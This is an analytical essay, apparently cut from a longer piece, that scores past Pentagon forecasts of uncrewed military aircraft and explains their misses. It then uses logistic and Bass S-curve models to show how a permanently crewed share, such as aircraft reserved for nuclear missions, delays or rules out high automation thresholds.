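| 2025 | Air combat, in place of the F-15 and F-16 | Missed; 826 F-16s remain |
| 2030 | Airlift, in place of the C-5, C-17 and C-130 | Open, but very unlikely |
| 2030 | Combined strike and air combat, in place of the F-22 and F/A-18E/F | Open, but unlikely |

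Of the nine forecasts whose dates have passed, two were about right, one came true late and six were wrong, as far as the public record shows. Secret aircraft could change this count slightly. Cancian mentions reports of a large stealthy drone called the RQ-180, but he thinks it is for reconnaissance.

The successes were in missions where a drone stays airborne for a long time, carries sensors or radios, and keeps away from enemy defences. The timetable's dates were too early for attacking defended targets and fighting other aircraft. The timetable was also wrong about refuelling and battle management, so danger to the aircraft can't be the whole explanation.

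It would be unfair to judge the roadmap as a plan. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official who worked on it, told reporters that it was a technology roadmap and did not direct "anybody to do anything". Even so, forecasters tend to treat such documents as evidence of what a military will buy. On this record, an official statement that a drone could do a job by a certain date was poor evidence that the military would have drones doing it by then.

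### Forecasts that are still open

General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in July 2024 that robots and other smart machines would make up as much as a third of the American military within 10 to 15 years, according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts*. The deadline falls between 2034 and 2039. Milley has also given a range of 25% to a third, which sets a minimum to test, since almost any smaller share would fit "up to a third".

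The forecast does not specify what the share measures. If small drones count, it may already have come true. If only full-sized aircraft count and the Air Force's crewed fleet stays at 4,674, reaching 25% would take about 1,560 uncrewed aircraft, about 1,370 more than the Air Force had in September 2025. To get them by late 2039, it would have to add about 98 a year, besides replacing any it lost or retired. By comparison, it asked for 91 new aircraft of all kinds in fiscal 2022.

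Milley also expected the number of human troops to fall as robots replaced them, but the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would raise it. One year's change is weak evidence about troop numbers in 2039, though it is a reason to score his forecast for machines separately from his forecast for troops.

The British government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set out a "20-40-40" mix for the British Army, with 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable uncrewed platforms and 40% consumables. The consumables include shells and missiles as well as single-use drones, so the 20% is not a share of vehicles alone. Excluding consumables, a third of the platforms would be crewed.

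The British Army has no nuclear weapons, so they don't explain the British figure. The planners wanted crewed vehicles to control the uncrewed ones. A military can therefore decide, for purely practical reasons, to keep a far larger crewed share than the American nuclear forces would require. But it could lower that share whenever one crew became able to control more machines.

### Why the earlier forecasts missed

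The simplest cause is that air forces replace aircraft very slowly. At the fiscal 2022 rate of 91 new aircraft a year, the Air Force would need 60 years to replace its fleet of 5,451. Even if every new aircraft were uncrewed and replaced a crewed one, a third of the fleet would take 20 years to convert at that rate. Congress's goal for deep-strike aircraft allowed only ten years, and the Air Force took delivery of no new bombers in that decade. The Air Force could therefore have met the goal only by buying a new aircraft almost at once or converting old ones.

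Congress slowed the shift to uncrewed forces. When the Air Force tried to retire its A-10 attack aircraft, for example, Congress forbade it. Members are also reluctant to lose flying squadrons from their districts, according to Cancian, so they have wanted the military both to adopt new machines and to keep the old ones.

Cost mattered more than the forecasters expected. In 2005 Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, a senior Air Force acquisition official, as saying that any aircraft large enough to carry a pilot might as well have one. Removing the pilot saves the weight and cost of displays and an ejection seat, but the drone then needs communications that an enemy can't jam or take over. Hoffman judged that the savings and the added communications roughly cancelled out. The roadmap's figures partly supported him. An average drone cost about $8,000 per pound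 of payload, compared with $7,300 for the F-35 fighter, although the long-term goal for drones was $1,800.

Hoffman's argument applies best to large, remotely controlled aircraft. It is weaker for small drones, which could not carry a pilot anyway, and for aircraft cheap enough to lose. A drone that flew itself most of the time would also depend less on communications. Better software could therefore change the result of his comparison, which is one reason the next 20 years may differ from the last 20.

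Technology explains some of the missed forecasts, but computing hardware improved about as fast as the roadmap predicted, or faster. The roadmap expected that by 2030 a processor able to carry out 100 trillion instructions a second, its estimate for the human brain, would cost about $10,000. Graphics chips that sell for much less already perform roughly that many simple calculations a second. The forecast for air combat was still badly wrong. Computing power was a poor guide to when a machine could do a fighter pilot's job, let alone when an air force would trust it to.

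Among the more ordinary problems, the roadmap listed drones' tendency to crash, the lack of safe rules for flying them among civilian aircraft, and officials' reluctance to let a machine release weapons. Radio frequencies were also scarce. But engineers solved some difficult problems well before the military bought the aircraft. In 2013 the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone, landed itself on an aircraft carrier, but the Navy did not go on to buy a strike drone based on it.

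The Pentagon's own decisions are a large part of why the timetable in its 2005 roadmap was not met. Much of that timetable depended on a single programme, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System, which was meant to attack defended targets and suppress air defences. The Pentagon ended the programme in 2006. A forecast that relies on one project can fail when that project is cancelled, even if its assumptions about the technology were sound.

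**Service preference** is harder to measure. Cancian writes that the Air Force strongly resisted drones in the 1990s and early 2000s, and that a service run by pilots has cultural reasons to prefer the term "remotely piloted" to "unmanned". Hoffman denied that pilots' attachment to flying had influenced his analysis, and the cost figures make his denial believable. But preferences can also affect which side has to prove its case, and when the evidence is uncertain, the other side usually wins. The roadmap predicted that planners would start asking why a human was still doing each mission, while Kowalski and Deptula wanted a reason to take the human out.

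### Whether nuclear missions explain any of the misses

Uncrewed aircraft make up 3.9% of the Air Force's fleet, and only 4.0% when its 100 nuclear bombers and command posts are left out. The remaining conventional aircraft include 222 C-17 transports and 45 B-1B bombers, all of which have crews. If reserving nuclear functions for humans had held automation back, the conventional aircraft should be much more automated than the nuclear ones.

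Nuclear missions also cannot explain why the Army failed to field uncrewed combat vehicles, or why the forecasts for refuelling and battle management did not come true. They might have had a small influence on air combat, since some F-15s and F-16s have a nuclear role, but the Air Force also kept pilots in the majority that do not.

Reserving nuclear missions for crewed aircraft could have mattered only for Congress's goal of making one-third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed. The Air Force had 159 bombers in 2013, the earliest year in the almanac's table. If 96 of them were nuclear-capable and had to keep their crews, 63 conventional bombers remained, or 40% of the force. To reach one-third, the Air Force would have had to fly 53 of those 63 without crews, which would have been possible in principle but very demanding. Today only the 45 B-1Bs lack a nuclear role. They make up 32% of bombers,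 so the goal would be just out of reach even if all of them flew without crews.

Even here, the nuclear mission probably didn't cause the forecast's error. The Air Force also had dozens of conventional bombers that it could have flown without crews, and it kept crews in all of them. Deptula's remark does suggest that some officers would have refused an uncrewed nuclear bomber if offered one, but they never had to because of slow replacement, cost and the cancelled programme.

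A nuclear limit is even less likely to affect Milley's forecast. If a third of the Air Force's aircraft became uncrewed, two-thirds would still have crews, far more than the 2% to 5% that might be reserved for nuclear missions.

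## How a permanently crewed share changes a projection

If an air force kept crews in 5% of its aircraft, the date when half of its fleet was uncrewed would hardly change, but reaching 90% could take about three years longer. The delay depends on the share of aircraft that keep crews and on the milestone the forecaster picks. An S-curve makes both effects easy to calculate.

### The S-curve and where it comes from

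An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. For a force that keeps some of its crews permanently, the formula is:

S(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

- S(t) is the uncrewed share of the force after t years.
- K is the ceiling, the highest uncrewed share the force can reach. It equals 1 − R, where R is the permanently crewed share, the fraction that policy keeps crewed however good automation becomes.
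- r sets the speed. With r = 0.20 a year, the ratio of converted platforms to those still waiting for conversion grows by about 22% a year.
- t0 is the midpoint, the year in which the uncrewed share reaches half of K and grows fastest.
- exp is the exponential function. The natural logarithm, ln, reverses it.

The formula adapts a model from *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971), which fitted many past cases of a new technology replacing an old one. If F is the new technology's share of the market, the ratio F/(1 − F) grows by a constant percentage each year. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978) describes the model's assumption that once a new technology has taken a few percent of the market, it goes on to replace the old one completely. The S-curve with a ceiling applies the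 same equation only to the part of the force that is not reserved for crews, so F becomes S/K.

Complete replacement of crewed systems is a doubtful assumption even where no policy prevents it. The US Air Force's uncrewed share passed 6% and then fell. Marchetti and colleagues examined about 300 cases of competition between energy sources and noted that no source had ever taken over the whole world market. Each peaked at 60% to 70% because a newer source had begun to replace it. A force could likewise stop short of full automation for reasons unrelated to functions reserved for humans.

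The other ancestor is the Bass model, which *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested on sales of eleven household products. It assumes that when a person first buys a product depends on how many others have already bought it. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, write the number of new adopters at any moment as (p + qN/m)(m − N), where N is the number of adopters so far, m is the number who will ever adopt, q is the strength of imitation, and p is the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do.

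If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the S-curve above, with q in place of r and m in place of K. In practice, the difference between the two models can be negligible. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both to solar panel installations, found a value of p consistent with zero, and concluded that both models described the growth equally well.

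A few officials and legislators make most of an armed force's purchases, so it is not much like a market of households. The S-curve is therefore a convenient way to describe how a force might convert, but it doesn't explain why it would. Marchetti and colleagues accepted that planners could steer a substitution in a state-run economy, which is closer to military procurement. They doubted that even planners could afford to support a losing technology "without special reasons", but a wish to keep people aboard nuclear bombers could well be such a reason.

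### A worked projection

Suppose a force is 7% uncrewed today and r is 0.20 a year. Both numbers are illustrative. With a permanently crewed share of 10%, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The ceiling K is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.
2. The time to the midpoint is t0 = ln((K − 0.07)/0.07)/r. This is ln(0.83/0.07)/0.20, or 12.4 years, when the force is 45% uncrewed.
3. The further time from the midpoint to any share S is ln(S/(K − S))/r. For 50% this is ln(0.50/0.40)/0.20, or 1.1 years, which makes 13.5 years in total.
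4. For 80% the further time is ln(0.80/0.10)/0.20, or 10.4 years, which makes 22.8 years in total.

The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Permanently crewed share (R) | Years to 50% uncrewed | Years to 80% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| 2% | 13.0 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| 5% | 13.2 | 21.0 | 27.1 |
| 10% | 13.5 | 22.8 | Never |
| 30% | 15.6 | Never | Never |

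A small reservation has little effect on when a force reaches a middle threshold, but it can delay a high one or rule it out. Reserving 10% of the force delays reaching 50% uncrewed by about seven months and 80% by almost three years. The force never reaches 90%, because the curve approaches that ceiling without touching it. The delay is longer at higher thresholds because conversion slows as the force runs out of platforms it may convert. At 80% uncrewed, a force with no reservation still has a fifth of its platforms left to convert, but a force that reserves 10% has only a tenth.

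The US Air Force might plausibly keep 2% to 5% of its aircraft crewed for nuclear reasons, which would delay reaching the 50% threshold by at most about three months. Other assumptions matter much more at that threshold, as the next table shows. Each row after the first makes one change to the example.

| Change | Years to 50% uncrewed |
|---|---|
| None (R = 0, start at 7%, r = 0.20) | 12.9 |
| Reserve 10% of the force | 13.5 |
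| Start at 3.9%, the Air Force's share in 2025 | 16.0 |
| Lower r to 0.15 | 17.2 |
| Use the Bass model with p = 0.01 and q = 0.20 | 10.2 |

The value of r is also very uncertain. Air Force figures imply an r of about 0.5 from 2005 to 2010, about 0.03 over the following dozen years and a negative value since then. At 0.03, a force that starts 7% uncrewed would take 86 years to become half uncrewed.

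Even an r of 0.20 is fast for full-sized aircraft. With no aircraft reserved for crews, the force in the example converts 5% of its platforms a year at the midpoint, or 250 aircraft in a force of 5,000. That is nearly three times the 91 new aircraft of all kinds that the Air Force requested for fiscal 2022. Someone who only wants to know when half the force will be uncrewed should therefore put most of their effort into estimating r and very little into R.

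### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Forecasters can't find the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to past data until the force is far along the curve, because forces with very different ceilings look nearly the same at the start. Before that point, forecasters need to study policy to estimate the ceiling.

| Year | Uncrewed share if R = 0 | If R = 10% | If R = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
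| 5 | 17.0% | 16.8% | 16.2% |
| 10 | 35.7% | 34.6% | 31.6% |
| 20 | 80.4% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| 30 | 96.8% | 87.4% | 68.5% |

After five years, the projected shares for a force with no reservation and one that reserves 30% differ by less than one percentage point, or 37 aircraft in a force of 5,000. That is smaller than the gap of 49 between two published counts of the Air Force's Reaper drones. A slightly lower speed would have the same effect as the reservation, since with R = 0 and r = 0.19 the share after five years would be 16.3%.

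*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is generally hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from early data. An S-curve combines a growth term with a damping term that slows growth near the ceiling. While the share is small, the damping term is close to 1, so early data show the growth rate but almost nothing about the damping. The paper also describes curves that grow at a constant percentage rate until they reach half of their ceiling and then slow down. For those curves, even perfect data from before the slowdown contain no information about the ceiling.

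The damping could easily start late in a military force. Sandberg and colleagues point out that early adopters may behave so differently from everyone else that their purchases don't indicate the final level of adoption. Drones first took over long surveillance flights away from enemy defences. The speed of that change is poor evidence about whether an air force will ever take the crews out of its nuclear bombers.

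In a simulation in the same paper, the researchers took five points from the first half of a curve whose ceiling was 1, added random errors, and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they already knew it. These averages probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They also say that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise found an "extremely wide" range of plausible ceilings using only early and middle data.

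Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis made the best-known attempt to measure the error by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb, given in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994), is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true value, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis 2007) repeats the result but gives the confidence as 95%.

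This is of limited help in estimating R. Suppose the force in the example has a true ceiling of 90%. It covers half of its curve when it is 45% uncrewed, so the forecaster would have to wait more than 12 years, until about a year before the force reached the 50% threshold. An error of 20% would then put the estimated ceiling anywhere from 72% to 108%, and the forecaster could not tell a reservation of 28% from none at all. A reservation of 2% to 5% would be undetectable until the conversion was almost complete.

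Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Modis writes that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. He compensates by running several fits and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He notes that this was within his expected error. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observed number of adopters. The solar-panel study estimated a ceiling only 6% above its latest count of 112,086 installations. That market may have been nearly full, but a curve fitted too low would have given the same result.

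According to Sandberg and colleagues, estimates of the ceiling made before the midpoint tend to be about twice the current level. For a force that is 7% uncrewed, this would give a ceiling of 14%, as if the government had permanently reserved 86% of its platforms for crews. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to think that growth will meet strong resistance early. *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some researchers trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

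*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) had similar trouble with real purchases. It fitted a Bass model to early data on solar panels and used it to predict the number of adopters in later quarters. The predictions were wrong by 47% on average, which the study attributes to the early stage of adoption. A model of how households decide whether to buy was wrong by only 16%. The military equivalent of modeling those decisions would be to study procurement plans and the rules that buyers must follow.

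In an apparent exception to this, Marchetti and colleagues used only data from 1900 to 1920 to reconstruct the world's mix of energy sources over the next 50 years, through a depression and a world war, with an error of about 7% at the end. Their model took the ceiling as given, since it assumed that the shares of all sources added up to 100% and that each growing source would displace older ones until a newer one displaced it. They needed the data only to estimate the speed and timing. Their result is therefore evidence that short records can work well when the forecaster knows the limit independently of those records, and Sandberg and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

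For military forces, the ceiling has to come from evidence about policy, such as laws, directives, crew decisions and procurement plans. Similarly, *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) lacked adoption data for self-driving cars, so it based market size on new vehicle registrations.

Policy evidence is also thin, so a range for R reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. Maier and Scherer handle this kind of uncertainty by starting with a probability distribution for market size, based on similar technologies or expert judgement, and updating it as sales figures arrive. For a military force, the starting distribution would largely determine the answer for a decade or more, because the early figures contain so little information about the ceiling. Similar technologies may not help much either. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion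 history* (2026) warns that a credible comparison is most likely to be missing when the technology is new, and no air force seems to have replaced most of its crewed combat aircraft yet.

### Fixed numbers and fixed shares

The formula uses a constant fraction for R, but governments usually reserve particular aircraft, so R changes with the size of the force. If 150 of a force's 5,000 aircraft are reserved, R is 3%. If the force then buys 5,000 drones and retires nothing, R falls to 1.5% and the ceiling rises from 97% to 98.5% without any change in policy. If the force instead shrinks to 3,000 aircraft and keeps the 150, R rises to 5%.

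If a government must keep a fixed number of crewed aircraft, it can still reach any uncrewed threshold below 100% by making the force larger. With 150 crewed aircraft, it would need 15,000 aircraft in total to be 99% uncrewed. A fixed share is stricter, because a government that must keep 3% of its aircraft crewed would have to add crewed aircraft as it added drones. The British Army's "20-40-40" plan sets proportions of this kind.

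Such a purchase can also push the uncrewed share past 50% without replacing any crews, as in the earlier count that included 5,000 small drones. A forecaster who wants to know about replacement should therefore project the number of crewed aircraft separately and then calculate the share.

Some limits on the uncrewed share come from how many drones each crewed aircraft can lead. If every crewed fighter leads two drones, at most 67% of the aircraft in those formations can be uncrewed, and if each leads five, 83%. This limit would rise as software allowed one crew to manage more aircraft, so it doesn't belong in R, which covers only what policy would keep crewed however good the software became.

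### If a government lifts the rule

A government could still lift a reservation it had called permanent. If the chance of that is 3% each year, the chance that the reservation survives 20 years is 0.97^20, or about 54%. The 3% is an invented figure, equivalent to about 11% per four-year presidential term, which falls between the 5% and 15% used earlier to illustrate how long the nuclear promise might last.

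In the example with R = 30%, the force never reaches 80% uncrewed while the rule stands. If the government lifts the rule, the ceiling on the uncrewed share rises to 100% and conversion can speed up again. The table shows the effect on this example.

| Rule lifted in | Uncrewed share at that time | Force reaches 80% in |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 31.6% | Year 20.8 |
| Year 20 | 60.1% | Year 24.9 |
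| Year 30 | 68.5% | Year 33.1 |
| Never | – | Never |

If the government lifts the rule in year 10, the rule has almost no lasting effect, because the force would not have reached 80% until year 19.9 even without it. If the rule lasts 20 years, the force still catches up within five years of its end. The force can reach 80% by year 30 only if the government lifts the rule by about year 26. If the chance of lifting it is 3% a year, there is a roughly 55% chance that this happens in time. A projection of "never" would therefore probably be proved wrong within 30 years.

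These dates assume that the force can start converting the reserved platforms at once, which depends on what it has been buying. An aircraft such as the B-21, designed with uncrewed flight in mind, might need new software and a lot of testing. A B-52 would probably need replacing, and that could take decades.

Forecasters should project the case where the reservation rule lasts separately from the case where it ends early, and report how likely each one is. Averaging the cases gives a date that describes neither well. A 30% reservation with a 54% chance of surviving 20 years has an expected value of about 16% at that point, and a projection with R fixed at 16% reaches 80% after about 27 years. But the force cannot reach 80% while the rule remains, and if the rule ends early, the force gets there years sooner.

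The yearly chance may also change over time. A rule might become harder to defend as the rest of the force loses its crews, or a serious accident with an uncrewed aircraft might strengthen it. Governments can also add reservations, which would lower the ceiling partway through the projection. Nobody has good data on any of these chances, so it helps to run the projection with a low and a high value to see whether the conclusion changes.

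### Dual-capable aircraft

A rule that requires crews on nuclear missions can also keep crews on conventional ones, because many nuclear-mission aircraft are dual-capable. How many conventional missions stay crewed depends on how the force assigns its aircraft.

Suppose a force of 5,000 has 500 dual-capable aircraft and needs 100 of them for nuclear duty at any time. If it permanently assigns the same 100, only those need crews, so R is 2% and, in the running example, the force reaches 80% uncrewed in 20.3 years. If all its dual-capable squadrons take turns and the aircraft have no uncrewed mode, all 500 need crews. R is then 10% and reaching 80% takes 22.8 years, although still only 100 aircraft are on nuclear duty at any time.

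Even if its aircraft can fly with or without people, a force that requires crews only for nuclear missions can end up with them on many conventional ones, because crews have to fly regularly to keep their skills. Suppose 100 such bombers fly 10,000 missions a year, of which 500 are practice for the nuclear role. If the force maintains 60 nuclear crews and each needs 50 flights a year, 3,000 missions will have people aboard. Only 5% of missions would require crews under the rule, but 30% would have them, and most of those would be conventional. Better flight simulators could reduce the number of flights each crew needs.

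### Rules about authority leave the ceiling alone

When a projection counts platforms, a rule should count toward R only if it requires people in the vehicle. The table applies two rules to a force of 5,000 aircraft, 150 of them nuclear.

| Rule | Highest possible uncrewed share of aircraft | Highest possible share of nuclear launch decisions made by machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
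| The president must order any nuclear use | 100% | 0% |
| All 150 nuclear aircraft must have crews | 97% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 0% |

The president's authority to order nuclear strikes leaves the ceiling on the uncrewed share of aircraft at 100%, because an uncrewed bomber can wait for his order. In the running example, the force still reaches 80% uncrewed in 19.9 years. The crew rule does limit that share, but on its own it would allow software to order a nuclear strike that people aboard the bomber then carried out.

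None of the public promises requires a crew, so an R of 3% must be based on other evidence, such as the decision to put two pilots in the B-21.

An authority rule could still slow the conversion. If a person must approve every strike, each new drone needs operators and a secure connection, and both cost money. If this lowered r from 0.20 to 0.15, the force would take 26.5 years to reach 80%, and the delay would be more than twice that caused by reserving 10% of its platforms. A government might also conclude that, because of enemy jamming, an uncrewed bomber could not reliably receive the president's orders. If it then added a crew rule to protect his authority, the forecaster would have to raise R from that point on.

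### Building the forecast

A forecaster can put these pieces together in five steps:

1. Define the unit. Decide whether to count platforms, missions, people or decisions, and which drones are large enough to qualify. Keep the same definition for the starting share and the final result.
2. List the reserved functions. For each one, note whether the rule covers authority, presence or process, and whether it comes from a law, a policy or only a habit. For a count of platforms, include only the functions that require people aboard.
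3. Set a range for R. Use a low, a middle and a high value, and include zero if no rule actually requires a crew. If the reservation is a fixed number of aircraft, recalculate R each year as the force grows or shrinks.
4. Model its removal. Choose a low and a high yearly chance that the government lifts the rule, then run the projection with and without it. A law will probably deserve a lower chance than a policy statement.
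5. Report results by threshold. Give a date or a range for each milestone and say which ones the reservation rules out.

The last table gives an example of such a report for a force that starts at 7% uncrewed. It uses the estimate of up to 5% for the Air Force's nuclear aircraft, assumes that any reservation stays in place, and adds a slower speed because r is so uncertain.

| Threshold | r = 0.20, R = 0 | r = 0.20, R = 5% | r = 0.10, R = 0 | r = 0.10, R = 5% |
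|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% uncrewed | 12.9 years | 13.2 years | 25.9 years | 26.4 years |
| 80% uncrewed | 19.9 years | 21.0 years | 39.7 years | 42.1 years |
| 90% uncrewed | 23.9 years | 27.1 years | 47.8 years | 54.2 years |
| 95% uncrewed | 27.7 years | Never | 55.3 years | Never |

Halving the speed of automation doubles the time needed to reach each level, and this delays the 50% level far more than the reservation does. But the reservation prevents the force from passing 95% unless the government lifts the rule or buys enough drones to make a fixed number of crewed aircraft a smaller share of the force.
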